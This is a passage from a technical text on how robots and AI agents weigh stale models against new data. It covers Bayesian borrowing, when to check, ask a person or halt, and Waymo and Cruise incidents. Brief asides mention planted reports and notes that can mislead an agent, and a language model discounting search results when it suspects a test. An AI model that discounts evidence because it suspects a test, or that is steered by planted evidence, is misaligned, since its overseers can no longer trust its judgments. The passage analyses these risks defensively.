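More unsigned messages may not help. If four arrive and each is independent of the others, the probability that the corridor is closed rises to 81%. But one person could have sent all four. Let $d$ be the probability that, with the corridor open, somebody floods the channel with false reports. Then however many messages arrive, they can multiply the odds of a closure by at most $1/d$. With $d = 0.05$, the probability can't exceed 17%. (The same cap explains why a language model that suspects an artificial test can dismiss any number of search results.)

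A second channel that the same person can't reach has its own cap. If $d$ is the same for both channels, the two caps multiply to 400, and the probability can reach 80%. One independent source can therefore raise the probability more than a thousand further messages on the first channel. The value of $d$ should be higher for a report that somebody would profit from planting.

An agent can make this calculation only if it knows where its evidence came from. It therefore needs to store the *provenance* of each note, meaning who supplied it, through which channel, when, and which earlier notes it draws on. Without this record, four notes copied from one web page look like four independent sources. The agent can also make the same mistake with its own notes, if it summarises a planted note and later retrieves both as separate evidence.

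## How far to discount a prior that conflicts with the data

An agent that has traced a conflict to its old model can keep the model but trust it less, instead of trusting it fully or deleting it. Medical statisticians have studied this option most thoroughly, because many clinical trials are too small to settle a question without data from earlier ones. For example, a trial of the lupus drug belimumab in children enrolled 92 patients, while earlier trials in adults had 1,125. The adult results make the children's trial far more informative if the drug works equally well in both groups, but they are misleading if it doesn't. A robot with an old map and a few new readings has much the same problem. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of "borrowing" old results in simulations based on six drugs.

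### Raising the old evidence to a power

The *power prior* discounts old data $D_0$ by a number $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta \mid D_0, a) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a}\; \pi_0(\theta).$$

Here $L(\theta \mid D_0)$ is the probability of the old data if the true value is $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is the prior from before there were any data. With $a = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with $a = 0$ the old data have no influence. For values in between, $n_0$ old patients count as roughly $a\,n_0$ (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026, *From priors to performance*), so with $a = 0.1$ the 1,125 adults would count as about 110.

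For bell curves, the power prior divides the old estimate's variance $\sigma_0^2$ by $a$, giving $\sigma_0^2/a$. In the earlier example of a wall mapped at 10.0 m and measured at 10.3 m, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm, full trust in the map ($a = 1$) gave an estimate of 10.15 m. With $a = 0.25$, the map's standard deviation doubles to 10 cm and the estimate moves to 10.24 m.

A fixed $a$ gives the same discount whether or not the new data agree with the old. The *normalized* power prior instead treats $a$ as unknown and estimates it from the data, but one old data set and one new one contain little information about it. In one of Fauvel and colleagues' tests, the old data counted as 106 patients per group when the drug worked equally well in adults and children, and still counted as 91 when it had no effect in children.

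### Adding a vague component

A *robust mixture prior* responds more strongly to conflict. It combines the old estimate with a much wider distribution that represents the possibility that the old data are irrelevant:

$$\pi(\theta) = w\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\theta).$$

After an observation $y$, Bayes' rule changes the trusted weight $w$ to

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{w\, m_{\text{old}}(y)}{w\, m_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-w)\, m_{\text{vague}}(y)},$$

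where each $m(y)$ is the prior predictive density of the observation under that component. (The changepoint calculation for the moved wall had this form, with a hazard rate as the weight on the vague part.)

Suppose the old estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and has 90% of the weight. The vague component is also centred on 0, but its standard deviation is 10. The new observation has a standard error of 1, so the two predictive variances are $1 + 1 = 2$ and $100 + 1 = 101$. An observation of 1 has a density of 0.22 under the old estimate and 0.04 under the vague component, which raises the trusted weight to 98%. For an observation of 5, the densities are 0.00054 and 0.035, and

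$$\tilde{w} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00054}{0.9 \times 0.00054 + 0.1 \times 0.035} = 0.12.$$

The final estimate averages the two components' estimates by their new weights.

| Observation | Trusted weight | Final estimate | Pull towards the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 56% | 2.86 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 12% | 4.65 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1% | 5.91 | 0.09 |

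If one unit is 5 cm, the last row corresponds to the 10.3 m reading of the wall, and the estimate is 10.296 m. The worst row is the one for an observation of 3, where the gap is large enough to do harm but too small to make the agent doubt the old value.

An observation of 4 leaves the agent undecided. It gives 56% probability to a value near 2 and 44% to a value near 4, and its final estimate of 2.86 lies between them. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, warn that a belief with two separate peaks signals unresolved conflict. A robot with this belief about its distance from a wall would do better to plan for both distances than for their average.

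### Discarding the old evidence below a limit

The simplest rule, *test-then-pool*, is to use the old data in full unless a test finds that they differ significantly from the new data, in which case the agent ignores them. A tiny change in the new data can therefore switch the agent from using all of the old data to using none.

Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, make the switch gradual. Let $z$ be the gap between old and new results, divided by its predicted standard deviation, as in the conflict tests described earlier. The degree of discarding is

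$$u = \min\left\{\left(\frac{|z|}{t}\right)^{k},\; 1\right\}.$$

As $u$ goes from 0 to 1, the trial's standard for declaring success moves from the one used when the old data are fully trusted to the one used when they are ignored. The case study uses $t = 3$ and $k = 4$, so a gap of 1.5 standard deviations moves the standard only 6% of the way (on a logarithmic scale), and a gap of 2.5 moves it 48%. At a gap of 3, where the conflict p-value is 0.0027, the old data have no effect. The wall's gap of 4.24 is well past that limit.

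Another rule for setting the power prior's discount picks the largest $a$ at which the p-value stays above a chosen limit. For the wall, a limit of 0.05 gives $a = 0.12$ and an estimate of 10.27 m.

### What borrowing does to error rates

A trial gives a false positive when its results suggest that a useless drug works. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real effect. Borrowing often raises power, but it usually also leads to more false positives.

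Suppose an old trial estimated a drug's benefit at 2, with a standard error of 1, and a new trial has the same standard error. On its own, the new trial counts as a success if its estimate is above 1.96. This gives a false-positive rate of 2.5% and, if the true benefit is 2, a power of 52%. With full borrowing, the new estimate only has to exceed 0.77. Power rises to 89%, but the false-positive rate rises to 22%. Ignoring the old trial and lowering the threshold to 0.77 would give the same two rates.

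*Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) cites a 2020 proof that, if a most powerful test of the new data exists, no method of borrowing from old data can gain power without raising the maximum false-positive rate, even if it discounts the old data when they conflict with the new. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) likewise finds that borrowing becomes useless if the false-positive rate must stay at 2.5% for every possible degree of conflict. Fauvel and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. When they compared each method with a test of the new data alone, set to have the same false-positive rate, power differed by less than one percentage point in 93.6% of comparisons.

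Trials that borrow old data only for the control group, the patients who don't get the new drug, are a small exception. If old and new controls are very similar, the extra data make the comparison more precise, so power rises and false positives fall. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and old data worth another 100. A robust mixture raised power from 60% to 80% when old and new controls matched, but both error rates improved only within a range of drift about a fifth as wide as the standard deviation between patients. Outside that range, the false-positive rate reached 17%, against a nominal 5%. The rate rises when today's controls do better than the old ones did, because the old data lower the estimate for the control group and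 make a useless drug look good by comparison.

A prior tends to do the most harm when its conflict with the data is moderate. A small gap does little harm even if the agent fully trusts the prior, and a large gap leads the agent to discount the prior heavily. Weru and colleagues found that false positives peaked when the gap was about two standard deviations of the old estimate. In Fauvel and colleagues' simulations, most methods gave better estimates than the new data alone only if the true gap was below about one and a half standard errors of the new estimate. Even if the old value were known exactly, a test at the 5% level would detect a gap of that size only about a third of the time. The agent therefore can't rely on a conflict test to detect when using the prior has started to do harm.

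The table compares some of the methods. The middle columns give the average squared error of the estimate relative to using the children's data alone, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column shows how often a 95% interval contained the truth when the drug did nothing for children.

| Method | Same effect in children | Half the effect | No effect | Interval correct, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
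| Full pooling | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Power prior, fixed $a$ | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Robust mixture | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Test-then-pool | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |

The *commensurate prior* treats the new value as the old one plus a shift of unknown size. It gained the least of these methods when the groups matched, but it was the only one that did no harm when they differed. Part of the difference comes from how strongly each method borrowed at the settings tested. At settings with similar false-positive rates, the fixed power prior was almost as accurate as the commensurate prior, so a method can do well without adapting. Sharp rules did worst. Compared with a test of the new data alone at the same false-positive rate, test-then-pool lost up to 28 percentage points of power, and the rule that sets $a$ from the p-value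 lost up to 22.

Conflict in the other direction reduces power instead. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that when the control group had drifted, several adaptive priors borrowed in the wrong direction, which severely reduced power. The paper's own method stopped borrowing in that case, so its power was 40%, the same as in a trial without old data. When the old and new data agreed, its power was 77%.

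### Should the worst case matter?

All these false-positive rates assume a particular amount of conflict. Some statisticians would rather average the rate over possible amounts of conflict, weighted by their probability under the prior. In Ratta and colleagues' trial, the mixture's false-positive rate could reach 17%, but its average was 4.9%.

Calderazzo and colleagues think the maximum false-positive rate still matters when the prior may be wrong, and their method can cap it. In their simulations, they capped it at 7.5%. For the same maximum, their rules lost less power than a robust mixture did, over a wider range of conflict between the prior and the data.

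Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, object that this repairs the wrong part of the analysis. They argue that an analyst who expects old and new data to differ should include the difference in the model, for example through an extra variance term, a mixture, or heavy-tailed distributions. They also find the worst-case calculation artificial, because it fixes the old data and the true value at a combination that is incompatible under the model.

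For an agent, Friede and Röver's approach seems more useful. A robot needs an estimate to plan with, and capping the errors of a single yes-or-no test doesn't provide that. But when a map is stale, the old data and the true value are incompatible, so the robot's designer should still test how the method behaves in that case.

### Letting conflict widen the answer

*Imprecise probability* avoids choosing a single discount. The agent starts with a whole set of priors, updates each one, and reports the range of answers. Suppose the old value is $y_0$ and the agent gives it as much weight as $n_0$ readings. After $n$ new readings with average $\bar{y}$, the estimate is

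$$\frac{n_0\, y_0 + n\,\bar{y}}{n_0 + n}.$$

Suppose the map's value for the wall can be anywhere from 9.95 to 10.05 m and can carry as much weight as one to eight readings.

| New readings | Range of estimates | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 to 10.05 m | 10 cm |
| 4, averaging 10.0 m | 9.97 to 10.03 m | 7 cm |
| 4, averaging 10.3 m | 10.07 to 10.25 m | 18 cm |
| 100, averaging 10.3 m | 10.27 to 10.30 m | 2 cm |

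Four readings that agree with the map narrow the range, but four that conflict with it leave the range wider than it was before any readings. An ordinary update would have made the robot more certain in both cases. The range widens because the robot doesn't know how much weight the map deserves. If the robot fixed $n_0$ at eight and varied only $y_0$, the range would be 7 cm wide after any four readings. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) therefore recommends varying both.

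*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies this method to the probabilities in a robot's model of its task, where a widening range can serve as a warning of danger. But if one end of the range is safe and the other isn't, the robot still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

### Settings chosen by hand

The result can depend heavily on the weight and width chosen for a mixture's vague component. In the worked example, the old estimate started with 90% of the weight and had 12% after an observation of 5. If it had started with 99%, it would have had 61% after the same observation.

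An engineer who widens the vague component to make an agent more open-minded can instead make it rely more on its old model. A wider component spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts no particular observation well. With a standard deviation of 100 instead of 10, the old estimate keeps 55% of the weight after the same observation, and with 1,000 it keeps 92%. Statisticians call this effect *Lindley's paradox*.

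Ratta and colleagues show that the paradox disappears if one chooses the weight on the old estimate and the width of the vague alternative together. They suggest asking an expert which observation would leave them exactly undecided about whether the old data still apply, then calculating the weight from the answer. If the answer is 4, the starting weight on the old estimate should be 88% when the vague alternative has a standard deviation of 10, but only 7% when it has one of 1,000. Both settings lead to nearly the same conclusions, so "90% trust in the map" has no definite meaning until one also describes the alternative.

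If the vague component is too narrow, it can itself distort the result when the conflict is extreme. Many trials give it only as much information as a single patient would provide, but even that can be too much. In Ratta and colleagues' trial, the false-positive rate eventually approached 100% as the conflict grew. Weru and colleagues found that a component with heavier tails prevented this but produced slightly more false positives under moderate conflict.

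### Distrusting one entry or the whole model

In most of these trials, the old data concern one number, such as the average outcome in the control group, but a robot's map may have 500 entries. Suppose one wall has moved and the robot applies a single power prior to the whole map. The discount of 0.12 that suits the moved wall would also increase the standard deviation of every correct entry from 5 cm to 14 cm, so the robot would lose most of the benefit of its map.

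Trials with several old data sets have a smaller version of this problem. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, distinguish a conflict with the old data as a whole from a conflict with particular sources. They review several ways to limit distrust to the sources that deserve it:

- Each source $k$ can have its own power $a_k$.
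- Each source can have its own bias, with a prior that pulls small biases to almost zero but leaves large ones alone. This suits a situation in which most sources are still right and a few are badly wrong.
- The analyst can consider every possible combination of valid and invalid sources and average over them. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations. A map with 500 entries has about $10^{150}$, so a robot would need an approximation.

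An agent that distrusts only the parts of its model that the data contradict trusts the rest too much, because changes often have a common cause. If builders have moved three walls on a corridor, the robot should also doubt its map's position for the fourth. Ohigashi and colleagues describe one method that draws all the powers $a_k$ from a shared distribution, so that evidence against some sources lowers trust in the others.

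The same idea works for map entries. Suppose the robot's prior for the share of entries that are still correct is Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 95%. If it checks 20 entries and finds one wrong, the mean stays at 95%. If it finds eight wrong, the mean falls to $31/40$, or about 78%, and the robot can use that as the probability that each unchecked entry is correct. It still has to decide which entries should share an estimate. Walls on one corridor probably should, but a renovation on the third floor is little reason to doubt the map of the basement.

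Imprecise probability also becomes harder to use with many parameters. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* measures the size of a set of priors by the ratio of the area under its upper limit to the area under its lower limit, where 1 means a single prior. According to the paper, combining independent limits for many parameters makes the results too cautious. If each of a map's 100 entries had a ratio of 1.1, the ratio for the whole map would be $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

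### Using these methods in an agent

Unlike a trial designer, a robot can often estimate the trusted weight instead of choosing it by hand. A persistence model gives the probability that an entry still holds, which can serve as $w$. For the mug on the kitchen table, that probability was 61% after a day. The distribution of places where people usually leave mugs can serve as the vague component.

Trials also analyse their data only a few times, while an agent updates constantly and may use the same readings both to set the discount and to update the estimate. Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, reduce this double use in trials with several interim analyses by setting the discount at each stage from data collected up to the previous stage. They also found that old data have more influence at the early analyses,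 when there are few new data, unless the method limits the borrowing in proportion to the new sample. A robot that has just re-entered a building also has few new readings, and these will hardly change a map it holds with high confidence.

The most important difference is that these methods treat the new data as sound. The more extreme an observation is, the more completely a robust mixture discards the old estimate, which is the wrong response to a broken sensor or a planted reading. An agent can allow for a bad reading as well as a wrong estimate by adding a vague component to its sensor model too. In the worked example, suppose the sensor also has a 10% chance of a fault that raises its standard error to 10. After an observation of 5, the probability that the old estimate is sound falls to 51% instead of 12%. A wrong estimate with a working sensor and a sound estimate with a faulty sensor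 are each 45% likely, so the agent again needs a third source.

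## Whether to carry on, check, ask a person or stop

Consulting a third source takes time and effort, so an agent with doubts about its model has to decide whether the doubt is worth acting on. Let $q$ be the probability that the part of the model it is about to use is stale. A persistence model can supply $q$ before the agent looks, and each alarm or clean look then changes it by Bayes' rule. (The p-value of a conflict test is not $q$. As the driving maps showed, the base rate matters too.)

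### Comparing expected costs

Suppose a delivery robot is about to follow a route on its map. If the map is stale, following it costs 1,000 on average, in whatever units the owner uses. The robot can first make a check that costs 5 and catches 90% of staleness without false alarms. It can also ask a person, which costs 40, and for now let the person always know the answer. If the check finds that the map is stale, the robot asks. The expected costs are

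$$\text{carry on: } 1000q, \qquad \text{check first: } 5 + 0.1q \times 1000 + 0.9q \times 40 = 5 + 136q, \qquad \text{ask: } 40.$$

Carrying on is best until $q$ reaches about 0.6%, where $1000q = 5 + 136q$. Checking first is best from there until $q$ reaches about 26%, where $5 + 136q = 40$. Above that, the robot should ask a person at once.

If nobody can answer in time, the robot's last resort is to halt, which we assume carries a loss of 100. Checking first then carries a loss of $5 + 190q$, so it is best up to $q = 50\%$. Above that, the robot should halt without checking.

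| $q$ | Carry on | Check, ask if stale | Ask at once | Check, halt if stale | Halt at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.1 | 40 | 5.2 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 6.4 | 40 | 6.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 18.6 | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| 30% | 300 | 45.8 | 40 | 62 | 100 |
| 60% | 600 | 86.6 | 40 | 119 | 100 |

With these thresholds, a car that gets one alarm from the 99% detector on an ordinary stretch of road should carry on, because $q$ is only 0.5%. The same alarm on a Pittsburgh tile that no car has entered for five months raises $q$ to 40%, and the car should ask a person. The lower threshold is also the value missing from the re-check schedules for mugs and sofas.

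The thresholds don't need to be exact. If $q$ is 30% and the robot estimates it at 20%, it checks when it should have asked, which raises the expected cost by 6. If $q$ is 10% and the robot estimates it at 0.1%, it carries on at an expected cost of 100 instead of 19. An agent should therefore care more about getting the order of magnitude of $q$ right than about its second digit.

The rule also allows only one check. A clean check at $q = 20\%$ leaves a 2.4% chance that the map is stale. At that probability, a second check is worthwhile unless it would miss the change for the same reason as the first.

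### Actions that can't be undone

Irreversible actions raise the cost of acting on a stale model, and the thresholds fall almost in proportion.

| Cost of acting on a stale model | Carry on below | Ask at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Always | Never |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.35% |

The robot should try without asking first in the top row, because undoing a mistake there is less trouble than asking a question. In the bottom row, it should ask even when it is 99.6% sure its map is right.

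Changing the action is often better than collecting more evidence. Suppose a software agent's notes describe a folder as an old backup that nobody needs. If the agent permanently deletes the folder and the note is stale, the loss may be 100,000, so at $q = 2\%$ the expected loss is 2,000. If the agent instead moves the folder elsewhere for a month, the only loss from a stale note is the effort of moving it back. The delay also gives the owner time to notice the mistake while it can still be undone.

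### When to hand over the decision

The oldest formal rule for handing over a decision comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal to answer cost $d$. If the machine's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing costs $1-p$ on average, so the machine should refuse when

$$p < 1 - d.$$

For the robot, $d = 40/1000$, so if it can't run a check, it should ask a person whenever $q$ is above 4%. Being able to check raises that threshold to 26%.

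Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, and a stale model gives the wrong probability. At $d = 0.04$, an agent never refuses when its model gives an answer a 99% chance of being right. But if there is also a 10% chance that the whole model is stale, and a stale model always answers wrongly, the real chance of error is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1$, or about 11%. That is above $d$, so the agent should ask a person. The estimate of $q$ therefore has to come from something other than the model's confidence.

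Chow's rule also gives every refusal the same cost, whoever deals with it. *Learning to defer*, a term that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, takes account of how good the person is. The designer trains the system on past cases that include the person's own answers. If questions cost nothing, the system should hand over a case when

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) > \max_y P(y \mid x),$$

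where $x$ is the case and $y$ runs over the possible answers. A system that is only 70% sure should still answer for itself if people get such cases right 60% of the time. But both sides of the inequality come from past cases, so a change in the world can make either of them wrong.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present KnowNo, which applies the idea to robots that plan with a language model. Their example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

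1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives a confidence to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a conformal threshold, of the kind that the failure detectors in an earlier section used.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option isn't among them.

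To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues collect $N$ scenarios with known right answers and score each one as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. For a failure rate of at most $\epsilon$, they take the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ in ascending order. With 400 scenarios and $\epsilon = 0.15$, that is the 341st score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.1. It asks if the plastic bowl has 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, and goes ahead if the plastic bowl has 0.93. In practice, they make the setting slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular scenarios collected. For a plan with several steps, they use the lowest confidence in any step.

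KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. In 2024, Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the language model stored explanations of similar cases before it answered, which further reduced needless questions.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the 400 that set the threshold, and that the person's answer is right. A stale model can break either assumption. The first can fail when the robot's notes are out of date. Suppose they list the mugs in the left-hand cupboard, but somebody has moved them. The language model may give "open the left-hand cupboard" a confidence of 0.95, so only one option remains and the robot doesn't ask. KnowNo can miss this error because it detects ambiguity, and outdated notes are often unambiguous.

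The guarantee also counts all failures equally. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a sponge in the wrong drawer, so a designer still needs the expected-cost rule for the dangerous cases.

### Slow people and people with the same old map

A robot that asks a person for help waits longer when other robots are asking too. Suppose one person answers questions from a fleet of robots and takes half a minute on average for each. If the questions arrive independently at 60 an hour, a robot waits about a minute for its answer. At 108 an hour it waits five minutes, at 118 it waits half an hour, and above 120 the queue keeps growing. If asking carries a penalty of 40 with a one-minute wait, and each further minute adds 10, the penalty is 80 for a five-minute wait and 330 for a half-hour wait, compared with 100 for halting. A request for help therefore needs a time limit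 and something for the robot to do when the limit passes.

When a fleet of robots shares a world model and the world changes, the robots all ask for help at once, rather than at different times as they would with unrelated faults. A manager who plans for the average rate of requests will then have too few people to answer them.

The person may also hold the same stale belief. Suppose the robot gives a 30% probability to a corridor being closed and asks a receptionist, who has heard about a closure only 40% of the time and otherwise assumes that nothing has changed. The answer "it's open" lowers $q$ only to

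$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} = 0.20.$$

The robot has spent 40 and is still far above the level at which it should carry on. It would do better to ask when the receptionist last walked down the corridor, because the receptionist's account is new evidence if they were there this morning, but not if they were last there a month ago and know only what the old map shows. A person can also be more out of date than the agent, as when a user's question to an assistant assumes an outdated fact.

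### What it means to stop

In automated driving, the standard term for a safe stop is a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the standard behind the term, requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would reduce it further.

A vehicle can also stop in more than one way. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, filed an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that describes Cruise's five levels of response to a malfunction (Cruise, 2024).

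| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Carry on for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Degraded performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | A secondary system slows the car gradually and steers it out of places like intersections |
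| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

These graded responses are sensible, but the car chooses among them based on faults in its own equipment. If its sensors and software all work but its model of the street is wrong, it uses none of them.

The secondary system on the fourth level is a *backup controller*. A well-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer make it safe.

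For the delivery robot, the simple controller could brake whenever the raw range reading falls below

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking rate. At 1.5 m/s, with 0.2 seconds and 1 m/s², that is 1.4 m. If builders have moved a wall one metre closer and the robot plans to stop half a metre short of the mapped position, the planned stopping point is behind the real wall. The backup still brakes in time because it doesn't use the map. It must also bypass any filter that discards short readings as passers-by, or it would inherit the map's mistake.

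A fallback is harder to keep independent of the doubted model when stopping on the spot isn't good enough. A controller needs to know where an intersection is to steer out of it, and it may get that location from the map in doubt. Pilots have an easier choice when a navigation receiver's integrity alert requires them to abandon an approach, because climbing away depends much less on the doubted position than landing does.

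### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go, and wait for the reply. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the waiting cars added to congestion.

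Waymo (2026) gave the figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first hours caused no notable trouble. At about 5 PM the requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 PM the company suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so the number of cars stuck at dark lights is unknown.

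According to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. (SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.) Stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, as Stanford CIS observed from pictures of the scene. The power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car can't ask for help without a connection.

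The cars had mostly recognised the change and had a workable rule for it, but the process for asking remote workers failed. Waymo had designed that process for an earlier, smaller deployment. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Hundreds of cars were sending remote workers nearly the same question, and one answer could have covered them all. Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars that answer in advance. It has also added an alert that detects change by monitoring the fleet's requests for sudden rises in questions about dead signals.

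The case also shows that the loss from halting depends on where the car stops. If halting in an intersection carries a loss of 600 instead of 100, checking first has an expected loss of $5 + 640q$, and halting at once is best only when $q$ is above 93%. A car that predicts it will be uncertain at the next junction should stop at the kerb before reaching it.

### The Cruise pull-over

On the night of 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, with the woman underneath. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the federal safety regulator, it did this because the software had classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The car was meant to stay where it was after some kinds of collision and to pull out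 of traffic after many others.

Koopman reconstructs the timing from the investigation reports. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit her and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged her for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car hadn't waited for them and was already pulling over.

The Cruise robotaxi had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Its cameras had recorded the first collision, it had been tracking the pedestrian until shortly before it hit her, and her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved. He also mentions a mapping error that helped cause the movement. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes Exponent's finding as an error in the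 car's estimate of its own location. The car chose how to stop using the same picture of the world that had just failed. Neither account calls the map stale, but a stale map could cause the same problem.

A much cruder check ended the movement. The woman's body resisted the car, a wheel spun, and the car entered one of its degraded states because its wheels weren't behaving as expected. It slowed to a halt without detecting that a person was under it. If it hadn't entered that state, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A simple comparison of commanded and actual motion thus worked better than the elaborate model, though it stopped the car seconds too late.

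The expected-cost rule would have favoured staying put by a wide margin. If blocking a lane counts as 100 units of harm and driving with a person under the car counts as a million, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds one in ten thousand. The chance is far higher after the car has hit a pedestrian who then vanished from view.

So stopping isn't always safe, and the cars that stood still at the dark lights should have moved. The Cruise car did move, but it should have stayed where it was. In both cases, "go to the minimal risk condition" was no substitute for estimating the consequences of moving and of staying still.

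### Halting early or late

The best argument for halting early is that the loss from halting is usually limited, while the loss from acting on an outdated model may not be. Halting also lets the agent wait for better evidence, if any is on its way.

Waymo's trouble with motorway construction zones shows the danger of waiting to act. On 20 April 2026, the company's safety committee began reviewing six recent events in which cars had failed to recognise closures, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. On 18 May, cars drove into active construction zones again. Restrictions followed, and in June Waymo recalled all 3,871 robotaxis with that version of the software. The recall notice attributes the problem to cars failing to recognise the zones or giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and doesn't mention an outdated map. But a lane closed since yesterday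 is the kind of change that a trusted map leaves out, and a car that doesn't notice the closure can't decide to stop for it. In such cases, only the company or a regulator, looking at several events together, can decide to stop the cars.

The simplest argument against halting early is the number of false alarms. The 99% detector raises about 181 false alarms per changed tile, so a car that halted at every alarm would lose about 18,200 through halts to avoid one loss of 1,000. Frequent halts can also harm others. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. A fleet that stops during an earthquake could block the roads that rescuers need. And if alarming evidence is enough to stop an agent, anyone who can plant such evidence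 can stop it.

Halting a whole fleet can make passengers less safe if the alternative is more dangerous. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure holds for the trips in question, sending the passengers back to human drivers would lead to more injuries. But the figure is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in a construction zone they don't recognise.

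On balance, stopping early makes sense when the possible loss is large or permanent and the agent can reach a place where stopping does little harm. When stopping is itself dangerous, slowing down early is better. A slower robot does less damage if its map is wrong, needs less room to brake, and gets more sensor readings before it has to decide. Regulators also have options short of a full stop. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the department's new powers to limit an operator's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. The new rules also require operators to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

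### Rules for resuming

A halted agent shouldn't restart just because its alarm has stopped. A stopped robot gets few new readings, so its tests may no longer raise an alarm even though the map is as wrong as before. Suppose the robot halted at $q = 60\%$ and its checks are independent. One clean check of the kind above lowers $q$ to 13%, a second to 1.5% and a third to 0.15%, so the robot needs three to get below the 0.6% at which it would carry on without doubt.

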